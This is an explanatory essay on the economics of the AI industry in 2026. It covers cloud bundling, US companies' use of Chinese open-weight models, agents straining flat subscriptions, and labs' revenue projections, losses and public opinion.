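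Microsoft's more reliable advantage is its customers. According to Suleyman, 493 of the 500 largest companies store and process most of their data on its systems. Its cloud also offers developers 11,000 models, so it can earn money from computing and software whichever one they choose. Narayanan and Kapur point out that Microsoft can bundle its Copilot assistant into office software that companies already buy, which makes the AI appear to cost nothing extra. Google can do the same with its Gemini models. OpenAI and Anthropic have to compete with these bundles for new customers, often while renting computers from Microsoft and Google.

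### Free models from China

The clearest evidence that many buyers don't need the best model is that companies use free ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their chairmen concluded that the models are inexpensive, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American systems.

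Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to the committees' findings as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) identifies that remark as the main reason for the inquiry. Airbnb and DoorDash both pay to run the models, but neither had paid a Chinese developer, so the company that trained the models doesn't get even the $2 in the table.

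DoorDash told the committees that it had made non-trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, meaning it had spent at least $5,000 running each family. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Even six months is short compared with the years it can take a company to change its main business software.

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Building on Moonshot's model lets Anysphere sell a product under its own name without paying for all of the training behind it.

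The committees also found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. Downloads are a poor measure of business, since one download can serve millions of customers or none. The chairmen also have reason to emphasize how far these models have spread, because they recommend barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. But the details about Airbnb and DoorDash came from the companies themselves.

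A free model can also become expensive. The chairmen write that Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies could keep running the models they had already downloaded, but those would fall behind newer ones. In the ranking the committees consulted, the top American open-weight model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. If either government cut off the supply of Chinese models, American labs would face much weaker competition on price.

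### The labs try to become hard to leave

Narayanan and Kapur don't expect the labs to settle for being commodity suppliers. They studied six earlier industries that needed expensive infrastructure, including railroads and electricity, and found that the builders rarely kept much of the value they created. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes this more to regulation. Cloud computing was an exception, partly because providers charged customers to move data out and signed them to long spending commitments.

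The labs are moving from selling models to selling products. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, and Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has grown very quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an agent that works alongside a team like an employee. Such an agent would gradually learn how a company operates, including things nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapur warn that it could become a digital employee that the company can't fire without losing what it knows.

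This would create the new point of control that Patel worries about, but the labs haven't established one yet. OpenAI's store for customized chatbots failed to attract lasting business, and older software companies such as Salesforce and SAP hold much of the data that would lock customers in. Evans doubts that chatbots will capture much of the value because he thinks they are a poor interface.

A lab could also avoid becoming a commodity supplier by having the best model. Microsoft and Canva pay for better models when they need them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose forecast Narayanan and Kapur describe, expects a split market in which people doing the most advanced work pay a large premium and everyone else makes do with open models.

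But the premium may not last long. In September 2026 an American lab reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's makers had considered it too dangerous for general release. If other abilities spread that fast, a lab would have only months to earn back what it spent on each lead before paying for the next.

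Even a company with a permanent lead might not earn most of the profit. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has almost no competition in making the most advanced processors, and Evans notes that it earned $53 billion last year. Apple, which buys those processors and sells phones directly to consumers, earned more than twice as much.

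## Will enough customers pay?

Whichever company ends up with the profit, the money has to come from customers. In *The AI industry's existential race for profits* (The Verge, 2026), an April episode of *Decoder*, Patel and his guest, Hayden Field, discuss whether it will come in time. AI companies have taken hundreds of billions of dollars from investors and have to become profitable before the investors stop giving them more. Patel calls the danger that they won't a monetization cliff.

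They concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. Patel thought Google was in less danger because its existing business can support its AI products until they find a market. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business, and both were preparing to go public, which would require them to publish their profits and losses. OpenAI's latest funding round had valued it at $852 billion.

### How agents break a flat subscription

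An agent works through a task on its own, whereas a chatbot waits for someone to type each message. The agent reads a file, picks a step, carries it out, checks the result and calls the model again for the next step, often sending along much of what has happened so far. One instruction can lead to hundreds of requests. Technology executives told Field that agents were using hundreds of thousands more tokens than ordinary chat.

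Agents are a problem for a company that charges a flat monthly fee, because the fee works only if most subscribers use much less than their plan allows, and an agent can keep running long after a person would tire of typing. When the research firm SemiAnalysis ran coding tasks until it hit the limits of the $200 monthly plans, it used $8,000 worth of tokens at Anthropic and $14,000 worth at OpenAI.

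Those figures are prices, and Anthropic's costs are lower. If it earns the 40 to 50 percent gross margin that Evans cites for the industry, $8,000 of tokens costs it between $4,000 and $4,800 to produce. Suppose an ordinary subscriber on the same plan costs $50 a month to serve, which leaves $150 of the subscription fee. Anthropic then needs at least 25 ordinary subscribers to make up for one who runs an agent up to the limit.

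OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs agents on top of models such as Claude, made it easy to become that one subscriber. In April Anthropic stopped letting people run OpenClaw on a standard Claude subscription and made them pay for the tokens they used. Field said the company explained that it had built its subscriptions for humans writing prompts. She found this reasonable but called the change a money grab, since subscribers could still use Anthropic's own agent, Cowork. The cost of the tokens explains why Anthropic wanted less of this use, but the exception for Cowork makes more sense as a way to keep customers inside its own products.

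OpenAI had made a harsher choice in March, when it closed its video app, Sora, and gave up a $1 billion deal with Disney. Patel said Sora cost too much to run and OpenAI needed the computing power for Codex, its coding agent. Field said Fidji Simo, one of OpenAI's top executives, had told employees in a memo to stop pursuing side quests and concentrate on coding and business customers. When chips are this scarce, a product survives only if it covers its costs and earns more per chip than whatever else the company could run on them.

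### Businesses and governments

Financial projections from OpenAI and Anthropic had leaked to *The Wall Street Journal* that week. As Field described them, OpenAI expected about $275 billion of revenue in 2030, and Anthropic expected $150 billion in 2029. Anthropic planned to spend a quarter to a third as much as OpenAI on training. Both projected a profit by about the end of the decade, and Anthropic thought it might make a small profit in 2026 before going back to losses.

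Field concluded that any profits would come from the "boring" side of the business, meaning sales to companies, governments and the military. Some enthusiasts will pay $200 a month, but she didn't think consumer subscriptions could bring in enough. To take in $275 billion a year from $20 monthly subscriptions, OpenAI would need about 1.15 billion paying customers, which is more than the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week that spring, paying or not. At $200 a month, it would need 115 million. An economist had told her that the labs must either sell to practically everyone on Earth or raise their prices a lot.

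She gave no figures for government contracts, so her case depends mainly on companies. Patel agreed that software development had become a real market for AI and said everything else was "wait and see". But companies can also cut their AI spending. Field had already heard from executives who were building their own tests to see which tasks needed an expensive model and which could move to cheaper or open ones.

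By September this was visible in data from Ramp, a platform that companies use to manage their spending. Fortune (2026) reports that the effective price American businesses paid for a million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to 68 cents. The share of usage going to the most advanced models also fell, from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent a month later, so some of the 41 percent price drop probably came from customers picking cheaper models rather than from labs cutting their list prices. Either way, businesses were paying less per token, while Krishna told Masters of Scale that token prices had to go "way up" to justify the investment.

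Ramp's data also show that the top 1 percent of spenders supply about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. In August, these customers cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent. If they kept to that lower level without hiring, the labs would lose about 8 percent of their business revenue. One month doesn't establish a trend, but a consumer company with hundreds of millions of subscribers wouldn't depend so heavily on a few customers.

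Patel had put the same worry to Suleyman in June. Amazon had taken down an internal leaderboard of AI use because employees were using tokens just to climb it, and Patel thought Uber had spent its token budget for the year without seeing the value. Suleyman said some companies had set the wrong budgets, which didn't mean people saw no value in the tools. He called them "massively beneficial" for software engineering. Both men can be right, but a lab earns revenue from wasted tokens only until the customer cuts its budget.

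### $250 for each new user

Krishna is more hopeful about consumers than Field is. He told Decoder in 2025 that the popular models had around half a billion users, and that it made economic sense to spend another $50 billion on a slightly better model if it attracted 200 million more. That works out to $250 per new user, not counting the cost of answering their questions.

Whether $250 is a good price depends mostly on how many of the new users pay. The table below assumes a subscription of $20 a month, of which the company keeps half after the cost of running the model. It leaves out the cost of serving free users.

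| Illustration: share of new users who pay | Needed from each paying user | Time to earn it back |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $250 | about 2 years |
| 23 percent | $1,087 | about 9 years |
| 10 percent | $2,500 | about 21 years |
| 5 percent | $5,000 | about 42 years |

If OpenAI's entire annualized revenue of about $50 billion in late 2026 came from $20-a-month subscriptions, 208 million people would be paying, or 23 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The real share paying that price must be lower, because some of the revenue comes from businesses.

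A slightly better model stays ahead for far less than nine years. Krishna could answer that the $50 billion brings in users, who may stay after the model is obsolete. But they'll stay only if the company keeps up with its rivals, which requires another expensive model.

He compared the contest to social media, where companies raced for users and worried about money later. Facebook never needed most people to pay, because advertisers did. OpenAI has hired people from Meta to build an advertising business, though Patel said in April that the ads had produced roughly nothing as far as he could tell. Field thought it was too early to judge. Advertising could make the outlook in the table's low rows much better. But the comparison fails in another way, since people stay on a social network because their friends are there, while a chatbot is about as useful to someone whose friends all use a different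 one.

Krishna's calculation also assumes that the users turn up. If all ten of the competitors he imagines spend $50 billion each chasing the same 200 million people, the industry will have spent $2,500 per person. Each bet can make sense for the company making it, even though the bets lose money as a group. Krishna seems to accept this. PC Gamer's *This is a race towards who can get more and more* quotes his response when Patel brought up Altman's confidence in earning a return. Krishna replied that it was "a belief" that a single company would get the whole market.

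### "The people do not yearn for automation"

Patel thinks most people don't want what the AI companies are selling. He made the argument in *BEWARE SOFTWARE BRAIN*, a solo episode from The Verge two weeks after the one with Field, and in the accompanying essay, *The people do not yearn for automation*. To someone with what he calls software brain, Zillow is a database of houses and Uber is a database of cars and riders, so it's easy to think that whoever controls the data controls the things it describes.

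This often works in business. A company already keeps its records in databases that it owns, and it can order its departments to make those databases work together. Much of its work is repeatedly collecting data, analyzing it and acting on the result. Patel says any process like that is "up for grabs", and he thinks this is why Anthropic concentrated on business customers and OpenAI turned toward them.

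People keep their email in Gmail, their messages in iMessage and their workouts in Peloton, and most of what they do isn't recorded anywhere. An agent becomes more useful as its owner connects more of this data, but Patel says that asking people to connect it all frightens them. His best evidence is the smart home. Apple, Google and Amazon have spent more than a decade trying to interest ordinary people in automating their lights and thermostats, and most people still don't care. Patel is an exception, and has automated his own house in dozens of ways.

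He then turns to the polls. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) describes an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, which found that 26 percent viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively. Nearly two-thirds had used ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot in the previous month. Gallup found that the share of Gen Z who felt hopeful about AI had dropped from 27 to 18 percent in a year, while the share who felt angry had risen from 22 to 31 percent. Patel says Gen Z uses AI the most.

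Altman has said that AI needs better marketing, and OpenAI bought the technology talk show TBPN partly for that reason. Patel answered, "You can't advertise people out of reacting to their own experiences." A good campaign might win over people who dislike AI because they haven't tried it, but hundreds of millions of people use it every week. In April, a firm that tracks public opinion told Field that the better known an AI company was, the worse people thought of it, and that Anthropic's reputation had slipped as more people heard of it. Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI* cites a workplace survey in which 46 percent of Gen Z workers said AI was making them "dumber".

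The technology blogger Gruber (2026) adds that the public was not this hostile to the web or the smartphone. He remembers people being curious and optimistic about both.

All of this is stronger evidence about politics than about sales. Pollsters asked people what they think of AI, not whether they'd pay $20 a month for it, and plenty of industries make money from customers who resent them. Willison (2026), who admired the essay, noted that ChatGPT's usage was still soaring. Hostility threatens the labs more directly through data centers, which they need to build to serve their customers, however many are willing to pay. Politicians of both parties now oppose data centers, and voters have removed local officials who supported them.

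The smart home comparison is more informative about demand, and better agents haven't yet ruled it out. In October, Karpf (2026) accepted in *The Infinite Money Trick* that the newest agents could do things the previous ones couldn't. He still didn't expect to try OpenAI's Dot or Meta's Muse, both personal assistants, because there was nothing in his daily life he wanted one to take over. Karpf is only one person and a self-described skeptic, but he takes the agents' capabilities seriously, and making them more capable wouldn't resolve his objection.

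### Suleyman on whether the products are good enough

Patel asked Suleyman in June whether any consumer product was worth the anger over training data and data centers. Suleyman, who used to run Microsoft's consumer AI products, rejected the premise and told The Verge that billions of people a month get "immense value" from chatbots. He gave the examples of a small-business owner making a cash flow forecast and a mother helping her child with homework. Patel replied that he wasn't claiming there was no value, only that people weren't getting enough to accept the downsides, and Suleyman said that was "fair enough."

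Suleyman also said that people would be right to reject the technology if it didn't make them healthier and happier, and described a new partnership with the Mayo Clinic to train a medical model. The model may be very valuable, but it is a product for hospitals. Patel had pointed out that Microsoft seemed to have moved from consumers to businesses, and Suleyman didn't dispute it.

His homework example shows how a chatbot can be useful without making money. If the mother uses a free chatbot, she may save the price of a tutor, but the company earns nothing from her and has to pay for the tokens. She would add to the usage figures and slightly increase the company's losses.

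The two also disagreed about how far AI's success in programming would spread to work that is harder to check. Patel gave the example of law, where a judge who finds a mistake in a filing can send someone to jail. Time spent checking AI's work reduces what customers will pay for it. If a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief and four to check an AI's draft, the client saves six hours' fees instead of ten.

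Suleyman replied that checking code isn't so simple, because running it shows whether it works, but someone still has to judge whether it's the app the customer wanted. He said models have improved at that too. He added that conversation has no automatic test either and that chatbots had reached human level at it, which Patel didn't accept. Patel conceded in September that the line between software and other work was blurring, which moves him partway toward Suleyman. The concession weakens the essay's argument about office work more than its argument about private life, because better checking would make a legal draft more valuable but wouldn't make people want to automate their time at home.

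### OpenAI's results in late 2026

OpenAI had plenty of customers by the end of the year. *The Wall Street Journal* put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though the company said it was growing rapidly. Axios later explained that the $70 billion figure widely reported in September counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $20, one lab may report $100 of revenue and another $80 for the same sale, so the labs' headline figures aren't directly comparable.

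Revenue is also a poor indicator of profit. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

If OpenAI's inference margin is near the 40 to 50 percent that Evans cites, serving its paying customers accounted for $5 billion to $6 billion of its spending. The other $15 billion or so went on training, salaries, free users and other costs. On this reading, OpenAI's losses come from competing to have the best model and the most users, rather than from the typical paid answer.

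Patel had suggested in April that the labs might eventually have less reason to keep paying for the next advance. If current models are already good enough to transform software development, a much cheaper one should be able to do the same work in a few years. OpenAI could then cut its largest costs, but it would have to be confident that customers wouldn't leave for a rival that kept improving its models. Field had watched start-up founders switch to Anthropic because they preferred its coding tools.

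Otherwise OpenAI has to grow to five and a half times its November revenue of $50 billion a year to reach the $275 billion it projects for 2030. At Krishna's price, a data center's first owner needs roughly $16 billion a year for each gigawatt, so $50 billion would pay for about three gigawatts, with nothing left for electricity or staff. OpenAI's projection for 2030 and Anthropic's for 2029 would together pay for about 27 of the 100 gigawatts Krishna counted in the industry's plans. Google, Microsoft and Meta have customers of their own to help pay for the rest, and cheaper chips would let each dollar of revenue pay for more capacity.
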